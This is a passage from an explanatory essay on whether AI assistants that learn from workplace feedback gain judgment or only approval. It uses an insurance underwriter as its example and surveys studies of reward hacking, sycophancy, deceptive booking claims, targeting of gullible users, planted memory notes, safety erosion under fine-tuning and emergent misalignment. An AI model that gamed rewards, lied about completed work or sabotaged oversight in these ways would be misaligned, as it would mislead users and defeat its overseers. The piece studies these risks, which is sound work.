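An assistant that already knew where to find the inspection report would save an office time on every application, but working faster is different from deciding better. The study also tested whether agents benefited from the content of their lessons. In one sequence, some agents received cards summarising what they had learned from earlier problems, while others received cards from an unrelated sequence. The relevant cards changed how agents began and searched, but did not consistently improve the final results. In some runs, an agent followed an earlier lesson too closely and settled on a weaker type of model.

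Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, and the sequences were short, so experience might matter more over hundreds of problems. On the artificial datasets, the speed advantage was larger on later problems than on the first for four of the five agents.

### Learning in a narrow job

Some systems already learn from corrections in factories, where the questions are narrower. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers maintenance questions on a Bosch production line by searching a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about past faults and repairs. When a worker reports a bad answer, maintenance experts check it, and staff use the feedback to fill gaps in the graph. By April 2026 the chatbot had given 10,664 answers. Workers had flagged 529 of them, and the experts confirmed that 400 were wrong.

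The confirmed error rate is 3.75%, but the true rate could be higher because nobody checked the answers that workers did not flag. To tell whether the chatbot improved over time, Bosch would need monthly error rates on comparable questions, not a single total. The example does show that a learning loop can run in daily use after its developers hand it over to the plant's staff.

Such a loop is easier to run in this job because a worker who follows a bad repair instruction often finds out the same day, much sooner than an underwriter hears of a claim, and experts can usually agree on whether an answer was wrong. The models can also be simpler. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) proposes a system in which engineers' corrections help retrain decision trees, small models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions.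 Engineers can rebuild such a model from all its past data at any time, so it need not lose what it learned earlier. Retraining a large language model from scratch after each batch of corrections would be far too expensive. Products with very many users can afford more frequent updates, as the code editor Cursor has done with live feedback.

### Testing for judgment

Learning a database's column names is useful, but it is more like learning where an office keeps its files than learning when to waive a guideline. The benchmarks measure this kind of learning because a computer has to be able to score the answers. Every checklist item in the *Continual Learning Exam* has a single, unambiguous expected outcome. Some items depend on a client's preferences or a profession's conventions, which a newcomer to an office also has to learn. But a case on which two good underwriters could reasonably disagree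 would not qualify.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents ImprintBench, a test that comes closer in one respect. It checks whether a system that has taken in new information can revise outdated beliefs, recognise gaps in its knowledge, and bring up a relevant fact that nobody has asked about. The senior underwriter recalls such a fact when an application mentions evening classes and she thinks of the varnish. But a system could recall every relevant fact and still prioritise the wrong one.

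An experiment on judgment would need cases in which following the written guideline is a mistake, paired with similar cases in which it is right. For example, one workshop might keep its varnish in an approved cabinet, while another has the same cabinet but leaves the varnish on a bench, a detail visible in only one photograph. A system would score a point only if it handled both cases correctly, so always following the guideline or always ignoring it would earn nothing.

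The insurer would run three identical copies of the assistant for a year. One would learn from the senior underwriter's corrections, and another would lose its memory after every case. The third would receive the same number of corrections from an insurer with different guidelines, to separate the value of this office's experience from the effect of having any notes. The insurer would then stop all learning and give each copy the same 100 new pairs. If they scored 60, 45 and 47, the office's own corrections would have added 13 points more than the other insurer's. With only one copy of each kind, chance could explain part of the difference, so the insurer would need to repeat the comparison in several offices.

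Underwriters who had trained none of the copies should set the acceptable answers, without knowing what the assistants had recommended. Otherwise a copy could score well by imitating its own supervisor's habits. If these underwriters split between two defensible decisions, graders should accept either and look at the reason given. A junior underwriter who joined on the same day could take the same test, which would show how the assistant's progress compared with a person's.

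Some of the pairs should involve a new hazard, as e-bike batteries once were, that appeared after the year began and that no guideline or past correction mentions. A copy that had only stored the senior underwriter's answers would have no answer to retrieve for these pairs. If it had learned how she weighs a fire risk, it should do better on them than the copy that lost its memory after every case.

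## Whether feedback at work teaches judgment or approval

An AI assistant that a senior underwriter has corrected for a year may have learned how she weighs fire risk, or only which recommendations she doesn't correct. Several companies already train models on how users respond to the models' output, and their results show how hard it can be to tell whether a model has learned judgment or only what users approve of.

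### Cursor's five-hour loop

The fullest public account of such training comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its programming agent, Composer, reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how the company updates Composer's weights based on users' responses. The benchmarks of learning at work, by contrast, tested systems with frozen weights.

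Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and a training run adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor then runs its in-house tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. The short cycle also helps the training because users are responding to almost the same version that the company is updating. Older responses would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

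Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are small, but whether an edit survives is a better measure than most because programmers often run code before keeping it. A kept edit is therefore partly outcome feedback, though it is also partly approval feedback, since a faulty edit stays in the code until somebody notices.

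The training also produced two cases of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools, such as a command that opens a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered this. They fixed it by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures.

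In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and the engineers changed the reward to stop the decline.

A simple reward rule shows why both tricks paid. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 and a failed one costs 1. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for trying is

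p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

On a hard task with p = 0.3, this comes to −0.4, so anything that earns 0 scores better than trying. Cursor could penalise every broken call, because nobody wants them, but not every question, because good programmers ask when a request is ambiguous. Knowing when to ask takes judgment, which the reward did not account for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is plausible for programming, but an underwriting assistant that referred every awkward application upward would look prudent, and the senior underwriter might take months to notice the problem. Reward hacking also occurs in simulated practice. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a later model in simulated sessions, where it began writing long passages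 of reasoning into code comments and continued until researchers adjusted the rewards.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what pleases them, even when it is wrong or bad for them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

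OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe answers. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

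The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's standard test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test showed that users liked the new model, but users can like a model because it is sycophantic. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, a concern they could not quantify, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

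Models can also learn flattery from sources other than user ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning only from general text and example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on people's preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

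This result does not rule out that live ratings teach flattery, because the models had learned from prepared sets of preferences, not from their own users. But it does mean that an insurer's assistant may flatter people on its first day. It also means that an assistant can learn flattery by copying people, not only through rewards. If the senior underwriter sometimes waives a clause to please a broker, an assistant trained to reproduce her decisions will learn to do that too.

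Even a slight preference for agreement can have large effects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how training against a learned reward can amplify a bias in the preference data. One common form of reinforcement learning shows the effect. If agreeing with the user earns an extra reward b, training changes the odds of agreement to

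new odds = old odds × e^(b/τ)

where τ (tau) is smaller the harder the training pushes for reward. Suppose the model initially agrees half the time and b is 0.1. With gentle training (τ = 0.1), it agrees 73% of the time. With harder training (τ = 0.02), it agrees more than 99% of the time, although the preference for agreement has not changed.

### Experiments on pleasing users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model might go to win approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and reacted badly to hearing about it, so the model learned to say it had made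 the booking. In another scenario, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the counselling scenario respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and it still gave everyone else appropriate advice. An underwriting assistant could similarly learn which of thirty underwriters never open the photographs, then do careless work only for them, with hardly any change in its average accuracy.

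The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Even when standard safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, the models still behaved harmfully, though they did better on safety tests. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

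These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. The experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would in a real product. Two later studies by Meta used real people and found milder problems of the same kind.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The results depended on how heavily the training weighted these reactions:

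| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Han and colleagues had measured approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their predicted changes in the number of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. But hearts mostly reflected a warm tone, and the model that predicted them was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

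Meta's engineers had a similar experience with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use of the product. The exception was version 12. A model trained to predict preferences from users' conversations favoured it in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a score above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far. It uses thumbs-up ratings to help select training examples, but no longer considers them suitable as a direct reward.

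The Meta studies also suggest that feedback can make a model ask too few questions, whereas Composer asked too many because its reward did not penalize asking. Nie and colleagues found that users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer, so a model trained on those ratings would ask too few. The chatbots that Han and colleagues trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. In each case, the training taught the model to follow a scoring rule that did not reflect when a question was worth asking.

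*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users also adjust their requests to the model, so a model can improve its score by leading them to ask for things it does well. Brokers who find that the assistant favours the phrase "approved cabinet" will start using it, and more recommendations will then pass without edits even if workshops store varnish no more safely.

Detailed feedback is more useful than a heart reaction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers with and without a user's comments. With the comments, the models fixed the fault the user had in mind much more often. But language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer because they lacked information the user had. An insurer that used an AI judge to screen the senior underwriter's corrections might therefore discard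 those that contained new information.

### How decisions change the data

Honest and detailed feedback can still mislead if the system's own decisions helped to produce it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a name to predictions that change what they predict. A traffic forecast, for example, can send drivers onto another road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which engineers fit a model to the data and the use of that model then changes the data. If D(θ) stands for the data that appear while a model with weights θ is in use, repeated retraining follows the rule

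θₙ₊₁ = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θₙ)

Suppose 4% of an insurer's restaurants would make a claim each year if its prices ignored their risk. The assistant predicts the claim rate, and the insurer uses the prediction to set prices. Each extra percentage point in the prediction drives away enough careful owners to add half a point to the real rate:

real rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted rate

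When the assistant predicts a claim rate of 4%, the actual rate becomes 6%. After retraining, it predicts 6% and the rate becomes 7%, and so on until both settle at 8%. The prediction is then exactly right and further retraining would not change it, but the insurer's own prices cause half of the claim rate.

Retraining does not always settle. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives a condition under which it must:

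ε < γ/β

ε (epsilon) measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β (beta) measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. In the restaurant example, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5, which is below the γ/β of 1, so retraining settles. If each extra point in the prediction raised the real rate by 1.2 points, predictions and prices would keep rising. The theorem gives no guarantee for a language model because it assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks.

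Language models have a related problem when they train on their own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites research in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost some of the variety in the original data. If the insurer trains its assistant on drafts that nobody edited, unusual cases may be the first to disappear.

### Hospital models that undo their own training

When doctors act on a correct warning, they can remove the evidence that it was correct. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors treat the patient more intensively, and the patient lives. The hospital's records now link dangerous symptoms with survival, and a model retrained on them may underestimate the danger of those symptoms.

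Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, changed some recorded deaths to survivals as if doctors had acted on its warnings, and retrained it. They set each version to catch 90% of deaths. Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted, one retraining reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27.

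Specificity varied a lot between periods, so the average over all retrainings, 0.48 with these interventions and 0.60 without them, is probably a fairer guide. The published version of the study appeared in 2023. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model that predicted kidney injury, because preventing kidney injuries had prevented some deaths.

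Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients had received an intervention, and also tried leaving those patients out. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored specificity. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction affected. The study used real records but simulated the doctors' behaviour, so the size of the effect in a working hospital is uncertain. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses the same issue as a practical problem for a Scottish risk score, because family doctors could already see and act on the old version's scores while developers were preparing its replacement.

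A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital does not offer an artificial lung to anyone below 10%, so the patient goes without one and dies. Retraining the model on that death further lowers the predicted survival of similar patients. The typhoid doctor's record of correct diagnoses was flawed in the same way, because he helped cause the outcomes he predicted.

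Checking a model's accuracy after deployment would not reliably reveal such harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while decisions based on it hurt patients, and that a loss of accuracy may mean its warnings are saving people. To tell whether the model is helping or hurting patients, a hospital has to know what would have happened to them if doctors had acted differently.

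### A thousand applicants

An insurer faces a similar problem whenever it declines an application. Suppose 1,000 businesses apply for cover and 100 of them are bad risks. The assistant flags 80 of the bad risks and 90 good ones, and the insurer declines all 170.

| Group | Applicants | Bad risks | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepted | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
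| Flagged and declined | 170 | 80 | 47% |

The insurer sees results only for the 830 businesses it accepted. If engineers retrain the assistant on those alone, bad risks make up 2.4% of the data. The assistant will underestimate the danger, and it will have almost no examples of the kinds of business it used to flag. It could start accepting such businesses, and the insurer would notice only when claims arrived.

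The engineers might instead treat every refused applicant as a bad risk and every accepted one as a good risk. The data would then show 170 bad risks, or 17%, and claims from the accepted businesses would eventually raise this to 19%. The 90 good applicants whom the assistant wrongly flagged would remain in the data as bad risks, so each retraining would teach it to repeat its mistakes.

The insurer can correct the estimate by accepting a random 5% of flagged applicants. On average this means 8.5 businesses, of which 4 are bad risks and 4.5 are good. Each of them stands for 20 flagged applicants, so the estimate of bad risks among all 1,000 is

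20 + 4/0.05 = 20 + 80 = 100

which is the true 10%. In retraining, engineers would count each randomly accepted case 20 times for the same reason.

If a good risk earns the insurer $1,000 and a bad one loses it $10,000, the random acceptances cost 4 × $10,000 − 4.5 × $1,000 = $35,500. This is about 6% of the $610,000 profit the insurer makes on the other 830 policies. In return, the insurer can learn which flagged applicants are good risks. If this lets the assistant recognise 40 of the 90 good risks, the insurer gains $40,000 on each later batch of 1,000 applicants.

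The estimate is right only on average. With 1,000 applicants, one extra bad risk among the randomly accepted businesses raises it by two percentage points, and the typical error would be about four points. With 10,000 applicants, the typical error would be a little over one point. The example also assumes that the insurer can recognize a bad risk after insuring it, but a badly run workshop may go years without a fire.

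An insurer would probably limit random acceptance to small policies and exclude applications that breach its basic guidelines, so it would learn nothing about the applicants it excluded. A hospital has much less freedom, since doctors can't ignore a random 5% of warnings that a patient is dying. It can assign treatments at random only where doctors are unsure which is better.

### Errors that pass into people and memory

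Random acceptance corrects the record of outcomes, but the assistant also learns from the senior underwriter's decisions, which it can influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The participants had a slight bias and called 53% of the groups sad. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated the bias and called 65% sad. When new participants saw the network's answers, the share they called sad rose from about 50% to 56%.

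The participants underestimated how much the AI had influenced them, and working with another person did not produce the same drift. An accurate AI improved people's judgments. The experiments were short, and judging faces has little in common with professional work, so they do not show how far an experienced underwriter would drift over a year. If she did drift, she would edit fewer of the assistant's drafts, and the insurer could mistake this for an improvement in the assistant.

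Attackers can put errors into a system's memory. An assistant that reads documents from outside the company and writes its own notes may save a false statement that someone planted in a document, such as a claim that the insurer no longer requires sprinkler clauses for a certain broker's clients. It could then retrieve the statement months later and treat it as something it had learned at work. Such a note can do more damage than a false statement in a single application, because it affects every case for which the assistant retrieves it.

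The insurer can reduce this danger by recording where each note came from and treating outside documents only as evidence about the application they belong to. Any note that relaxes a rule should need an authorised person's approval. These precautions take staff time, and they don't help if an authorised person makes a mistake.

### Remedies and their costs

The senior underwriter could decide a random sample of applications before seeing the assistant's drafts. This would give the insurer a record of her own judgment and show whether her decisions were drifting towards the assistant's. It would take longer than editing drafts, so most offices could probably do this for only a small share of cases.

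Having several people judge the same case helps separate sound decisions from personal habits. For both training and testing, Nie and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot responses judged by one person with pairs on which three people had agreed. Training on single judgments worked about as well, but testing on them hid most of the improvement because they were too noisy. An insurer could therefore train the assistant on edits from one underwriter per case and save the panel for test cases. But leaving out every case on which the panel disagreed would remove many of the hardest ones.

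If an underwriter gives a reason with each correction, the assistant can tell whether she deleted a clause because the storage was safe or as a favour to a broker. But explaining every correction slows her down, and when she is busy she may write "not needed" each time. The insurer could ask for reasons mainly when she overrides a guideline, much as actuaries have to explain a departure from a standard.

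Companies can also train less aggressively on approval. When Han and colleagues gave "Love" reactions the lower weight, the helpfulness score of the chatbot they tested fell a quarter as much as it did with the higher weight, and the chatbot still received more hearts. A limit like Meta's 65% serves the same purpose. Engineers have to find such limits by trial and error, and a model that has learned to deceive a few careless users may stay well within them.

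Before releasing a new version of an assistant, a company can test it on real past work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take earlier conversations, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write a new one. OpenAI notes that many ordinary tests cover only the faults their designers anticipated, and that models can often detect that they are being tested. An insurer could replay last quarter's applications in the same way. The replay would show how the new assistant's recommendations differed from the old one's, but not how brokers would adapt to them or whether the declined businesses would have had fires.

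### Where outcome feedback is good enough

Outcome feedback can teach judgment when it arrives soon, is available whatever the system decides, and covers many similar cases. The system must also be unable to score better without doing better work. The first three conditions describe what Hogarth called a kind learning environment, and the last adds protection against a learner that is very good at finding loopholes.

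Video recommendation systems receive fast and plentiful feedback. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on users' real responses with training on a model's predictions of those responses. Training on real responses increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on predictions. But longer watch time does not show that people were glad they watched, so even plentiful and accurate feedback can measure the wrong thing.

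An insurer can divide underwriting into parts and use outcomes where they are informative:

| What the assistant judges | What shows whether it was right | Typical wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a form matches the photographs | A site inspection | Weeks | Inspectors visit only some sites |
| Which missing facts to ask for | Whether the answers change the decision | Days | The underwriter may already have drifted towards the assistant |
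| How likely a small shop is to have a fire or theft | Claims from many shops | A year or more | Declined shops produce no claims |
| Whether a large liability risk is worth taking | Claims and court awards | Several years | Few similar cases, and changing laws and prices |

Inspections are the best place to start. The assistant could predict how each workshop stores its varnish, and an inspector who had not seen the prediction could then check. If the insurer chose some of the sites at random, the results from those sites would not depend on which ones the assistant found suspicious. The assistant would then learn from how workshops actually store varnish, and could discover that the senior underwriter trusted cabinets too much.

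For large liability risks, the insurer will have to rely mostly on the opinions of experienced underwriters for years at a time. If several underwriters review each case independently and give their honest reasons, an assistant could learn to decide much as they do. This would be real professional skill, but the assistant would also learn any mistake they all shared, and their feedback would not correct it before the claims came in.

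## Whether values hold while a system keeps learning

As an assistant learns to make decisions the way experienced underwriters do, its values may also change in ways the underwriters did not intend. This value drift can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing to prevent the others.

The simplest way a system could lose a value as it learns is by forgetting it. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to refuse to deceive people. In January a broker asks it to reword a restaurant's fire history so that a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) will overlook two fires, and it refuses. By December it has had four rounds of training on corrections about clauses and prices, none of them related to honesty, and it agrees to the same request.

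Training a system on a narrow task can also change its character more broadly. Another insurer trains its assistant on letters that play down what a policy excludes. The assistant learns to write such letters, and it also begins telling the senior underwriter that it has checked photographs it never opened.

The assistant may also learn a bad habit from the office even when the training works as designed. If the underwriters skip inspections only for one favoured broker's clients, it learns to do the same.

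### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found early evidence of forgetting. They collected 330 harmful requests across 11 kinds of use prohibited by Meta's or OpenAI's policies, and used GPT-4 to grade how harmful each model's answers were. At first, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the most harmful grade to 5.5% of the requests. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, the figure was 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fraud and deception was among the categories where safety weakened most consistently.

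Training a model to be obedient did far more damage. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats. After ten passes of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very harmful answers to 87.3% of test requests, up from 0%. The test requests addressed the model by its new name, so the figure measures its behavior in that role. Still, an insurer that trained its assistant never to argue with underwriters would be teaching it a milder form of the same obedience.

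A system that learns at work goes through many updates. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small open models on three harmless tasks in turn, in all six possible orders: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They then tested the models on 240 harmful requests. On average, the share of requests obeyed rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B.

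The order of training mattered a great deal. Training on science questions left Llama at 10.4% when it came first, but at 47.7% on average when it came last. An insurer therefore can't test one kind of update and assume it will have the same effect a year later. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that this erosion compounds as a model adapts to one field after another, but in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results it didn't always compound. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last stage, though no order brought either model back to where it had started.

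Ordinary checks of the assistant's work could miss all this. The models lost at most 2.3 points, on average, of the skill they had gained on earlier tasks, so catastrophic forgetting weakened their refusals but barely affected their work. The models also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, a change staff would probably have welcomed. Llama originally refused 72.4% of these requests, and after the three tasks it refused 12.3%.

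These are small models, and stronger safety training may hold better. In the same test, Gemma-2-9B's rate rose only from 2.1% to 8.5%.

### How one bad lesson can change a model's character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

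In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

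Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Training strengthens such a character because doing so makes the wrong answers more likely, and the character's other behaviour becomes more likely too. The researchers found an internal feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the retrained models behave better.

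Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) tested a similar explanation by blocking part of a model's internal activity throughout training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. But the blocking also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on. Nadaf tested only one mid-sized model, so the method may work differently in others.

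When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Few insurance offices would produce corrections that poor, although the researchers warn that lower proportions are not necessarily safe. Real office documents may also be less dangerous than the experimental data. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), training on human-written stories of villainy and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same stories did. An underwriting assistant's training data would fall between the two, since the senior underwriter edits AI-written drafts.

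The model's existing knowledge may also matter. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. If so, teaching an assistant an unfamiliar local rule would be safer than correcting its report to say a roof is sound when the photographs show holes in it.

### Cheating that spreads

A model can learn bad behavior through reward hacking even when nobody writes bad examples for it. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the kind of coding tasks the company actually used. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent.

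Wang and colleagues had found a weaker version. Their models that learned to cheat on real coding problems did not become broadly malicious, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a separate study of the same question, found that misalignment rose when models began to cheat and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to. Learning tricks like the broken tool calls of Cursor's Composer could therefore affect a model's behavior well beyond the tasks where it uses them.

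One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which engineers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise. The model can then learn the behaviour without taking on the character of a cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way scored almost as well as models that had never cheated. The researchers also trained a model on documents asserting that cheating on tasks was compatible with good conduct. The model endorsed this view when asked and defended it in debate, but it still became misaligned once it learned to cheat. A model's stated beliefs are therefore poor evidence of how its conduct will generalise.

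### Drift without any change in weights

Freezing a system's weights does not guarantee that its values will hold. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that changed by retraining their weights, storing memories, making tools or reorganising their own workflow, and found that safety declined with each kind of change.

In the memory experiment, an agent built on the programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% without these notes to 54.4% with them. The model's weights, and therefore its safety training, had not changed, but notes about getting programs to work evidently overrode part of that training.

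In the workflow experiment, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% for a more mechanical reason. Software searched for the best way to organise an agent's programming work, and settled on producing three answers and choosing among them. The choosing step favoured detailed solutions, so a fully working malicious program could be chosen over a harmless imitation. An insurer could make the same mistake by having the assistant draft three recommendations and keep the most complete, since a draft that declines to answer will usually look the least complete.

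Reusing tools was a third weakness. When agents wrote small programs for one job and reused them in another, they did the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

Shao and colleagues also observed a simulated customer-service agent develop a habit while it kept notes over 100 rounds of conversation. Its conduct stayed stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Its safety collapsed by round 60. An underwriting assistant could similarly learn that waiving an inspection pleases a broker, and a quarterly average might hide when the habit began.

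*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially well-behaved models began breaking rules when doing so earned more reward, and that successful rule-breaking spread through groups of agents. This is the closest experimental parallel to a junior colleague learning an office's bad habits, but the agents played artificial games with known rewards.

Even memories of proper work can cause problems as they accumulate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions and no attacker. Every 200 interactions, they paused to give the assistant the same 40 test requests and compared its answers with those of a copy without memory. Violations caused by memory generally increased as the store grew. They reached 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through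 old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that kept only recent events. The test requests had already caused problems in a pilot, so real offices should see lower rates.

In one of their examples, two emails correctly gave two employees' severance payments as £15,000 and £25,000. The assistant summarised these in its memory as a range for all European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. Much of this is closer to carelessness than to a change of values, but it can lead to the same breach of confidence or false promise. In another test, agents kept their memories in plain files that anyone could read. They became more likely to expose passwords as the files grew, and none of them flagged the problem.

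### How well the remedies work

The obvious precaution is to use smaller training steps. Qi and colleagues found that larger steps generally did more damage. *DataRx* (2026) reports that making the steps ten times as large greatly increased the loss of safety in three models, but usually improved their performance on the new task. The model with the weakest initial safety training deteriorated badly even with small steps.

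Engineers can also use replay, mixing old safety examples into the new training data. Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data and cut the rate of very harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the model's original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further.

Another approach penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

training loss = error on the new cases + λ × distance from the original model

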